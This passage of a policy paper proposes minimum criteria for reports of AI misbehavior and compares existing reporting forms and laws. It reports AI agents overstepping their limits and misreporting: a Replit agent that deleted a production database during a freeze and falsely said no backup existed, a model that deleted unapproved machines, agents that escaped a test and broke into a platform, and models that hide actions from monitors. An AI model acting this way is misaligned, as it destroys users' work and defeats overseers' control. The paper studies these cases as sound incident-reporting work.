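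A threshold like this needs a minimum number of attempts. Two successes in four tries is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that 50% is far too high, because a vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario. An attacker who puts malicious text in front of 10,000 agents needs only a 1% success rate to hijack about 100 of them. But a company has to decide which reports to pay for, and a researcher who gets no reward can still report the problem.

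Making reproduction a minimum criterion for misbehavior reports would have worse effects. It would exclude many rare behaviors and any case whose snapshot or environment no longer exists. The Trip Helper customer could not run the test properly, because she does not have the agency's system prompt or tools. If she had to wait for Halden to reproduce the booking, the company she was reporting would control whether her report was valid. Cattell and colleagues object to a similar arrangement for flaws, arguing that a vendor should not have sole authority to decide whether to recognise a problem, especially when only the vendor can verify it. They propose an independent panel for appeals.

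Their process lets the vendor reject a submission if the sample inputs and outputs do not support the claim. That is a sensible test for a report of a flaw, but a failed re-run does not contradict a report of a single case.

Reproduction can still affect what happens to a report after it arrives. An engineer might reasonably start with a fault that appears in half of all runs, because it will be easier to diagnose and its repair easier to check. But a team that always worked in this order would leave rare and serious cases until last. An agent that deleted a company's backups once, but not in 100 re-runs, could still do so in 3% of runs, and its report should probably come ahead of one about a chatbot that reliably gets a customer's name wrong.

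## What existing AI reporting forms and laws already require

The Trip Helper customer could report her unwanted flight to Halden, to a public incident database or to a security organisation, and she would have to answer different questions for each. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 such reporting systems before building their own form, FLARE-AI. Laws in the EU, California and New York also require some developers to report incidents, but only after events far more serious than an unwanted flight.

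### Twelve reporting systems

The survey covered forms from developers, security organisations and public databases, and the OECD's proposed framework. The table orders them by number of required fields. A range means that some answers trigger further questions.

| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
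| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| OECD framework | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 7 | 29 | No |
| Google's AI reward program | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
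| AIAAIC, a public repository | Vulnerabilities, hazards, incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |

The two shortest forms belong to companies that take reports only about their own products, while the three longest belong to security organisations that take reports about anyone's products. A longer form does not necessarily cover more kinds of information. By Longpre and colleagues' count, MITRE ATLAS covers 19 kinds with its 53 fields, while the OECD framework covers 21 with 29. Only the CERT and Google forms include a question about whether the reporter has already made the problem public or is about to, which the people who receive reports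 consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

Many flaws affect several companies' models, so a careful researcher may have to fill in several of these forms. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Even databases with similar aims record different information. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and compared the data each made public in May 2024. Only six fields matched: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the names of the system's developer and deployer. These fields describe an event and give its approximate date, but they don't include the model or the reporter. Agarwal and Nene also found that four named people had submitted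 about half of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. Most of its entries came from news stories, so these submitters were probably not witnesses.

### FLARE-AI and the form it grew from

FLARE-AI developed from a flaw report form that Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed in March 2025. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say each report needs the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags to help the recipient set priorities. For flaws in a model's outputs, they recommend adding figures on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. They also wanted a central body to pass each report to every company affected. The team planned a prototype website for the form, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025). FLARE-AI followed in the summer of 2026, after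 consultations with 49 experts.

A FLARE-AI report starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question ends the ordinary form and directs the reporter to specialist authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The answers to the other two determine which of four types the report belongs to. The unwanted flight would presumably be a real-world incident, since it cost the customer money and involved no attacker. The coding assistant's false claim about its tests would be a hazard, because the programmer lost only two minutes.

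The form then shows only the fields relevant to that type, up to 30 in all. Six are always required:

- a reporter identifier;
- the AI system;
- the classification of the flaw;
- a description;
- the categories of impact;
- a timestamp.

Three of the four drug criteria have a counterpart in this list, but the patient has no clear one. The reporter matches the reporter, the system matches the drug, and the classification, description and impact together describe the event. A session identifier would point to a particular episode, but it is optional, and the only timestamp in the example report that Longpre and colleagues print records when the report was created. A user could therefore submit "Your model lies about test results" as a flaw report without identifying any occasion on which it did, which a case report would need to do.

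The required identifier seems to conflict with the designers' statement that FLARE-AI allows anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues do not explicitly reconcile the two, but the rest of the design suggests that the identifier is an entry in the computer record that need not reveal a name. An early version required contact details, but the designers made them optional after experts called them a barrier. A reporter can also complete the form and download the result without proving who she is. When a report does carry an identifier, the system stores it as a one-way hash, a code that nobody can easily turn back into the original. For the purposes of drug-safety reporting, such a code could help match two reports from the same person, but it could not be used to contact her with questions.

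The 2025 form required instructions for reproducing the flaw, but the 2026 form, FLARE-AI, makes them optional. The 2025 form was for outside researchers, who usually find a flaw by triggering it repeatedly, while FLARE-AI is also for ordinary users, who may have seen the behavior only once. For much the same reason, FLARE-AI accepts "unknown" when a reporter cannot identify the model.

FLARE-AI has had little use so far. Zhu and colleagues released it on 1 July as a demonstration that delivers reports to only a few organisations. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and pointed out confusing terms and missing options, but nobody has measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form also does not prepare reports in the format that a regulator such as the EU's AI Office would need.

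### Three templates from policy research

The OECD published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025 as a basis for comparable reports across countries. Of its 29 items, 7 are mandatory. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as more focused on deployment than the other frameworks they reviewed. Its items cover how people were using the system, how much autonomy it had and whether several systems interacted. They also cover who was affected, with options such as children, businesses and trade unions, and whether the system caused the harm directly or only contributed. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but the framework also covers hazards. Some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information within government, but the public cannot yet submit reports through it.

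*AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a broader duty to report all incidents and near misses, however mild. Reports would cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. The technical data would include the system card, the model card and a datasheet, which describes the data behind a model. A developer could attach these documents in minutes, but a user would first have to work out which model she had been talking to.

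The most detailed template for a single incident comes from Sidhu and colleagues themselves. It has 17 required fields, one of which the computer fills in:

| Part of the template | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Initial, follow-up or final; date of submission | Incident number |
| Reporter | Surname, first name, affiliation, role | Contact details |
| Timeline | Start, detection and end dates | |
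| Event | | What the system did or failed to do |
| System | Model name, model version, intended use | Actual use, autonomy, tools, safeguards, architecture |
| Impact | Who was affected, how, type of harm | Number of people, economic damage |
| Cause | Suspected factors, as text and as tick-boxes | |

The Trip Helper customer would struggle with this template because it asks for the model's name and version, which she doesn't know, and has no "unknown" box for either. She would also have to suggest a cause, though she could tick "unknown" for that. Describing the booking, which she could do well, is optional. This may be an oversight, since a report with no account of what happened would be of little use.

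The template also makes harmless misbehavior hard to report. The reporter must choose at least one type of harm, such as physical injury or damaged reputation, and cannot choose "none." Someone who caught the coding assistant's lie before it caused harm would have to tick "other" and explain. This is surprising, because Sidhu and colleagues regret the lack of near-miss reporting for AI.

Other parts of the design are closer to good drug-safety practice. An authority gives the first report a number, and later reports refer to that number, so they can add information about the same case. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, which is a simpler version of E2B(R3)'s null flavors. Under the instructions for the description, the reporter should describe observable behavior and avoid causal explanations, much as a drug company must keep a reported symptom such as "felt dizzy"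 separate from its own diagnosis.

### EU rules for high-risk systems

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reports mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models.

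Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess credit. The provider, normally the company that developed the system, must report a "serious incident" to a national authority. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- someone's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
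- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider has 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), points out that the Act does not define a plain "incident" and creates no duty to report one.

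Under Article 73 of the Act, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This resembles the test for solicited drug reports. The Act has no equivalent to the presumption of suspicion for spontaneous drug reports, so a provider that doubts its system was responsible can more easily decide not to report than Norvane can when a pharmacist calls.

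The Commission published a draft reporting template with the guidance in September 2025. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), the template has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. Under the Commission's approach, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the provider identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. These identifiers work well for a hospital machine but less well for a chatbot whose model can change while its name stays the same.

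The provider then answers two open questions, what went wrong and what probably caused it, and can leave the definitive cause for a final report. The questions about impact are mostly about users. In a hiring system the user is the employer, so a form that asked only about users would miss applicants the system wrongly rejected. The incident's end date is also ambiguous, because it could mean when the harm stopped or when someone repaired the system.

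Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for authorities among the purposes of these rules, but the warnings will probably start later than planned. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice inviting comments on the drafts, gave August 2026 as the starting date. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws.

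It is less clear whether the amendment also postponed Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) connects serious-incident reporting with the amendment's grace period, which suggests that it did. The guidance and template still appear to be drafts, a year after the consultation closed.

The amendment also changes who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now solely supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and will receive their serious-incident reports. This rule would cover a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model, but not Trip Helper, because the agency and Halden are separate companies.

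### EU rules for the most capable models

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models "with systemic risk", along with the measures they take in response. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the chairs who drafted the relevant code of practice describes these as the most advanced models on the EU market. Following the code is a voluntary way to meet this compulsory duty. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to these models but not to AI systems built on them, so it would cover Halden, if Petrel 3 were capable enough, but not the travel agency.

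Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report contains under Commitment 9 of the code: the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The company sends its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates it every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) records that the Commission published a matching template in November 2025.

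Under the code, companies must also look for incidents they did not detect themselves, by following media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users, other companies and third parties a clear way to report incidents to them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* stresses that these duties last for the model's whole life cycle. They are the nearest equivalent in AI law to a drug company's duty to take in reports from doctors and patients, although the code does not make each report a case for the regulator.

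Outside reports have already been needed. By September 2026, OpenAI had filed an EU incident report about AI agents that had taken over a German wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered the takeover, which neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught.

Another weakness is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI said the unreleased model was mainly responsible.

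The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies to a model that escapes a supposedly closed test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An escape involving only unreleased models is an obvious example of one that might not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident, so the regulator learned of it despite this uncertainty. The Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

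### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
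3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Act limits "catastrophic risk" to dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category is unusual because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. Under this category, developers also need not report deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

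Under SB 53 as enacted, the developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The last item fills a gap in the EU rules, since a model can deceive its developer long before release. Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, though few would be able to see an incident of this kind.

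New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version instead adopts California's definition, which includes deception that causes no harm. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the reporting deadline is 72 hours and the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

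### What falls below the legal thresholds

The table applies the EU and California definitions to cases of misbehavior. It does not cover whether the company involved would have a duty to report. The last case is hypothetical. No regulator has ruled on these cases, so the answers are interpretations.

| Case | Serious incident in the EU? | Critical safety incident in California? |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran | No, because nothing on the list of harms happened | No, because it deceived a user and not its developer |
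| Trip Helper books a flight the customer declined | No, because the loss is too small | No, because nobody was hurt |
| Claude Code reportedly deletes 48,000 files | Perhaps, if the loss is serious harm to property | No, because nobody was hurt or deceived |
| An agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test uses fake identities to push malicious code | Probably not, because no harm resulted | No, because it deceived an outsider |
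| A model hides what it is doing from its developer's monitor during ordinary internal work | No, unless harm follows | Yes, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Even the last case depends on the developer's judgement. A developer could catch its model hiding something and still conclude that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased.

High thresholds are defensible when a legal duty carries short deadlines and possible penalties. Drug regulators also reserve their shortest deadline for the most serious cases, but J.K.'s dizziness is still a valid case that the company may have to submit later. The AI laws have no such lower tier. They require a report within days if an event meets the definition, and otherwise require none. Other events can only be reported through voluntary forms, and a regulator may never see those reports.

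### The schemes side by side

The table compares the schemes against elements that a misbehavior report might need. "Included" means Sidhu and colleagues or OlarteMoure list the item but don't say whether it is compulsory. A dash means the published description lists no separate item for that element, though a reporter could often mention it elsewhere.

| Scheme | Episode or affected party | Reporter | System and version | Event | Prompt | Reproduction |
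|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 flaw report | Timestamps required | Optional; anonymous reports allowed | System required | Required | — | Required |
| FLARE-AI | Session and affected groups optional | Identifier required, contact details optional | Required, or "unknown" | Required | — | Optional |
| OECD framework | Included | — | Included | Included | — | — |
| CSET components | Included | — | Included | Included | — | — |
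| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Dates and affected parties required | Name required, contact details optional | Both required | Optional | Absent | Absent |
| EU draft template, high-risk systems | Included | Included, as administrative information | Included | Included | — | — |
| EU code, Commitment 9 | Required | — | Model's involvement required | Required | — | — |
| California's SB 53 | Date required | — | — | Required | Absent | Absent |

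The schemes are most alike in how they cover the event. Nearly all cover the system too, but only the template by Sidhu and colleagues requires the exact version. The laws contain few requirements about the reporter because the company with the duty to report also files the report. A regulator can therefore receive a complete report without learning who first noticed the problem or whether that person agrees with the company's account.

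The most striking gap is that none of the schemes has a separate required field for the prompt, or what someone asked the model to do, although a root cause analysis under the EU code would almost certainly have to cover it. Most of the schemes focus on harm, which people can usually recognise without seeing the prompt.

Only the two forms by Longpre and colleagues, which borrow from computer security, include fields for reproduction. Those fields hold instructions for triggering the flaw, so a recipient would not necessarily learn how many attempts had failed.

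None of these schemes appears to cite E2B. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI to work with the formats that security teams use for software vulnerabilities, and Sidhu and colleagues draw on AI regulation, technical standards and research on incidents. The 15-day deadlines in the EU and California match the deadline for reporting serious and unexpected drug reactions, but nothing indicates that lawmakers took them from drug-safety rules.

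## A draft minimum for AI misbehavior reports, tried on two cases

The draft below adapts the four drug criteria to AI. It is an original construction, and no regulator, company or standards body has adopted it. A report that an AI model misbehaved would be valid if it had:

1. an identifiable episode, shown by a session identifier, a link to the conversation, or a rough date with enough detail for someone with the logs to find the run;
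2. an identifiable reporter who saw what happened, or an accountable reviewer, meaning an identifiable person who has read the log;
3. a suspect AI system, named as precisely as the reporter can, and at least well enough to show whose logs to search;
4. an event, meaning what someone asked the system to do, what it did and what it should have done.

Instead of a name, an anonymous reporter can give a link or session identifier that leads to a checkable record. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong date for a treaty, do not count as events unless even one occurrence would be unacceptable.

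A valid report can be very short. "On 12 October, about 3 pm, Trip Helper booked me a flight after I told it only to show me some. R.S., booking QX41" would pass. As with J.K.'s email about Tarvolin, passing means only that the report contains enough information to submit.

### The record beyond the minimum

An investigator would need much more than this, often from people other than the reporter. The full record has 20 fields.

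| Field | Nearest E2B(R3) element | Who can fill it | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case numbers and linked reports | C.1.1, C.1.8 to C.1.10 | Sender, receiver | No |
| How the report arose | C.1.3 | Sender | No |
| Setting: live, internal or test | C.5.4 | Deployer, developer | Code if empty |
| Session identifier or link | D.1 (patient's name or initials) | Reporter, deployer, developer | Yes, or a date with details |
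| Date and time | E.i.4 | Reporter, deployer, developer | Yes, or an identifier |
| Reporter or reviewer | C.2.r | Reporter, reviewer | Yes, or a checkable link or identifier |
| Contact details | C.2.r.2 | Reporter | No |
| Sender | C.3.2 | Sender | If someone forwards the report |
| AI system, in the reporter's words | G.k.2.2 | Reporter | Yes |
| Model snapshot | G.k.4.r.7 (batch) | Deployer, developer | Code if empty |
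| Access channel and mode | G.k.4.r.10 (route) | Reporter, deployer | Code if empty |
| System prompt and settings | G.k.4.r (dosage) | Deployer | Code if empty |
| Tools and permissions | None | Deployer | Code if empty |
| Request | G.k.7.r (indication) | Reporter | Yes |
| Action or output | E.i.1 | Reporter | Yes |
| Expected behavior | None | Reporter | Yes |
| Harm and outcome | E.i.3.2, E.i.7 | Reporter, deployer | No |
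| Transcript | C.1.6 (documents held by sender) | Deployer, developer | Code if empty |
| Reproduction status | G.k.9.i.4 | Anyone who tries a re-run | Code if empty |
| Sender's explanation | H.4 | Deployer, developer | No |

EMA's edition of the E2B guide lets a sender leave out empty optional fields. The draft is stricter with companies, because they may have their own reasons for leaving a field blank. A company that leaves out the snapshot, deployment context, transcript or reproduction status has to enter a reason code, such as MSK for information it is withholding. Members of the public can ignore the codes.

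### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that he founded. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held the real data. SaaStr later said the database contained 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

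According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent also had a file of standing instructions to show every proposed change and wait for permission. It ran a database command anyway, then told Lemkin that no backup existed and that nobody could undo the deletion. But there was a backup, and he recovered the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post: "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*).

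The case meets the draft minimum. The date and the details identify the episode, Lemkin is a named witness, the name "Replit" shows whose logs to search, and the agent broke an explicit instruction. NDTV dates Masad's post to 20 July, so Lemkin's report would have been valid two days before the company confirmed it.

Published accounts disagree on details that the fuller record would have to settle, including which model the agent used. heise online reports that it was apparently Claude Sonnet 4, which had replaced Opus 4 for cost and performance reasons, while The Stack describes a combination of the two. The product's name doesn't identify the model, because Replit has changed models over time. Its release notes list Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the agent in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 for one of the agent's modes in April 2026.

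Reports of the outcome also conflict. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", which SaaStr's account contradicts. The entry is dated 19 July, so its sources may predate the recovery. The AI Incident Database records this deletion as incident 1152 and files The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) under that number. Anyone combining the two collections would have to notice that both entries describe the same case.

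The agent's own statements are poor evidence. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "destroyed months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. SFist (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent also said it had "panicked". SaaStr says the agent "lied" about recovery, but adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may simply have been wrong.

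Restoring the data could have destroyed better evidence, because a rollback also reverts the conversation with the agent, according to Replit documentation quoted in The Stack. The Stack also reports that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. An investigator would therefore have to ask Replit for its log, and a company in Replit's position should save a copy of that log before it repairs the damage.

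### Three virtual machines at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) describes a similar mistake inside the company in three sentences. A user had approved the deletion of three remote virtual machines, computers simulated in software on a server. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be gone, and stopped after the user objected.

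An automated monitor wrote this account, and the card doesn't identify anyone who checked it against the log. The user saw what happened, but the card doesn't show that the user reported it, so the user is more like a patient than a reporter. The case therefore fails as published, because it has neither a reporter nor a reviewer. OpenAI could fix this by stating who has read the log and whether the log supports the summary. A job title would be enough to identify the reviewer.

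The case comes closer to meeting the other three criteria. The card gives no date or run identifier, but OpenAI could probably find the run from the mix-up between two sets of three machines. The system and the event are both clear, since the model had permission to delete particular machines and should have asked when it could not find them.

It is less clear whether the machines were real. The account appears in a section on simulated deployment, in which OpenAI takes the beginning of an earlier internal session, has the new model continue it, and uses another model to imitate the tools. If the session was simulated, nobody lost any work. But OpenAI introduces the account as a summary of "internal traffic", and the user objects partway through, which is more likely in a live session. The account therefore probably describes live internal use, which OpenAI could easily confirm.

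### Both cases in the record

The next table shows the record completed using only published information. UNK means an answer must exist but nobody has published it. MSK means the publisher evidently had the information but withheld it. NI means a reader cannot tell whether there is anything to report. NA means the field does not apply.

| Field | Replit database | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
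| Case numbers and linked reports | AI Incident Database 1152; separate OECD entry | NI |
| How the report arose | User's public posts | Automated monitor |
| Setting | Live use of a demo app with real data | Internal use, probably live |
| Session identifier or link | UNK | UNK |
| Date and time | On or shortly before 18 July 2025 | Before 9 July 2026 |
| Reporter or reviewer | Jason Lemkin | UNK |
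| Contact details | Lemkin's X account | UNK |
| Sender | NA | OpenAI |
| AI system | "Replit" | "GPT-5.6 Sol" |
| Model snapshot | UNK; Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps with Opus 4 | UNK; possibly a pre-final version |
| Access channel and mode | Replit's platform; mode UNK | Coding agent; mode UNK |
| System prompt and settings | Some project instructions; the rest UNK | UNK |
| Tools and permissions | Could change the production database | Could stop programs and delete files on remote machines |
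| Request | Build an app, but change nothing during the freeze | Delete three named machines |
| Action or output | Deleted the data; said nobody could restore it | Ran a destructive cleanup on three other machines |
| Expected behavior | Wait for permission; describe the backups correctly | Ask about the missing machines |
| Harm and outcome | Data restored; working time lost | Unsaved work possibly lost |
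| Transcript | Screenshots; the rest UNK | MSK; summary only |
| Reproduction status | NI | NI |
| Sender's explanation | Replit: an agent in development changed production data | NI for this case |

OpenAI replaced the machine names with numbers, which works well because a reader can still see that the model cleaned up machines 5, 6 and 7 when the user had approved 1, 2 and 3. The missing model snapshot matters more, because some of the sessions in OpenAI's simulation came from a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the incident did too, the released model may behave differently.

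Neither company has published a re-run. A re-run by Replit would now be of limited use, because the company has since separated its development and production databases and the agent might issue the same command without damaging live data.

### A cropped screenshot and a "rare" behavior

Suppose someone crops the date and the chatbot's name out of @quietharbor's screenshot, in which a chatbot tells a user to stop taking insulin, and a million people see the cropped version. The event is the only item the draft requires that the image still contains, and the number of views adds no evidence.

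The best follow-up question is "Can you send a link to the conversation?" A working link would supply everything missing. If the conversation no longer exists, the receiver would have to ask which app it was, what day it happened, and whether the poster was the person using the app.

Screenshots can be much better than this. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one from a user named Shumer, showing a coding agent running a command that permanently deletes files. Shumer acknowledged giving the agent full access to the computer. The reporter, the system and the action are known, and Shumer can answer questions about the rest.

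A system card can fail for a different reason, which is that it describes no specific episode. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that internal monitoring caught "rare cases" of a certain kind of misbehavior. This identifies the model and the type of event, but not a particular run. The follow-up question would be "Can you describe the most serious of these runs, give its date, and name someone who has read the log?" An answer would produce one valid report.

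A more precise figure would fail for the same reason. OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison doesn't identify any particular run.

### Would a low bar let in fabricated and trivial reports?

Anyone could invent a report that meets the minimum. A customer who regretted buying a ticket could claim that Trip Helper ignored an instruction, and a language model could write a thousand such complaints in an afternoon.

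The main protection against false reports is that a valid report can be checked against someone's logs. The travel agency will find no such session if R.S. made up the booking, and it will find the request in its log if R.S. really asked for the flight. A computer can check session identifiers, so fakes that include one would be easy to reject. A person has to check reports that give only a date and a description, and a receiver with too many of these could reasonably check the serious ones first.

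This protection is weaker for a model that runs on the reporter's own computer, because the reporter can edit the log. It also depends on companies searching honestly, so the record should show who looked for the episode and what they found.

Triviality is hard to judge because a report can be useful even when the incident did little lasting harm. In the Replit case, the app was a demo and the data was recovered, so The Stack had a point about the consequences when it called the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup". But within days of the complaint, Replit had begun to separate its databases and was working on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

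A severity scale based on conduct would handle such cases. OpenAI's monitor rates severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking for approval. The Replit deletion would probably rank high even though the data survived.

### Would a high bar lose early warnings?

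The report on the virtual machines deserved attention, but it would have failed the draft minimum because it had no reviewer. Three days after the date on OpenAI's system card, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded complaints from several developers that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission. The virtual machine case was an early example of much the same problem.

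There are two replies. First, OpenAI could have supplied a reviewer in minutes, and a regulator that accepted every monitor's summary unread would also receive the monitor's mistakes. Second, an incomplete report is still available to anyone who wants to act on it, as the hospital consultant's letter about Tarvolin was. The receiver should keep such reports searchable and mark what is missing from each.

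A valid report might not have prevented the deletions either. People lost files even though OpenAI's public card had already advised users to supervise the model during long coding tasks. The card also included a test of whether models avoid overwriting a user's changes, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, below its predecessor's 0.88.

The objection is stronger against criteria stricter than the draft's. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and that finding them then depends entirely on the people affected. Those people are often the least able to name a model version.

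Requiring the snapshot could delay the investigation of a new fault. Suppose a fault leads to five reports in its first week, and an assessor investigates once three of them are valid. If each reporter has a 90% chance of meeting the draft minimum, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three valid reports is 99%. It falls to 6% if a stricter rule also requires the snapshot and only 20% of reports can meet it. That 20% is about how often Vermeer and colleagues found batch numbers for biologics.

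### Making the version or the transcript compulsory

Among the experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted, those who file reports wanted a simple form, and those who receive them wanted enough detail to decide what to handle first. A receiver might therefore prefer a minimum that includes the model snapshot or the full transcript (every message that the user and the model exchanged). The table applies each rule to the four examples, assuming that someone has answered the follow-up questions.

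| Rule | Replit database | Virtual machines, with a reviewer | Screenshot, with a link | One Mythos 5.1 run, with date and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft minimum | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Draft plus snapshot | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects, unless the page shows it | Rejects until Anthropic adds it |
| Draft plus transcript | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects until Anthropic adds it |
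| Draft plus snapshot, for developers' reports only | Accepts | Rejects until OpenAI adds it | Accepts | Rejects until Anthropic adds it |

The transcript rule gives the oddest results. It accepts a stranger's chat about insulin because the company hosts a copy, but rejects a deletion that the chief executive of the company responsible has confirmed. It would also favour short chats over long agent runs, which are harder to export and more likely to contain private code.

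Under the snapshot rule, Lemkin would have needed Replit to confirm which model deleted his data, and the company would have had little incentive to help him complete a report against it.

The last rule seems fairer because developers can look up the snapshot themselves, but a developer could easily keep an embarrassing case out of the system by leaving the field blank. A separate duty to supply the snapshot by a deadline would avoid this. The report would be valid without the snapshot, and a developer that missed the deadline would be in breach.
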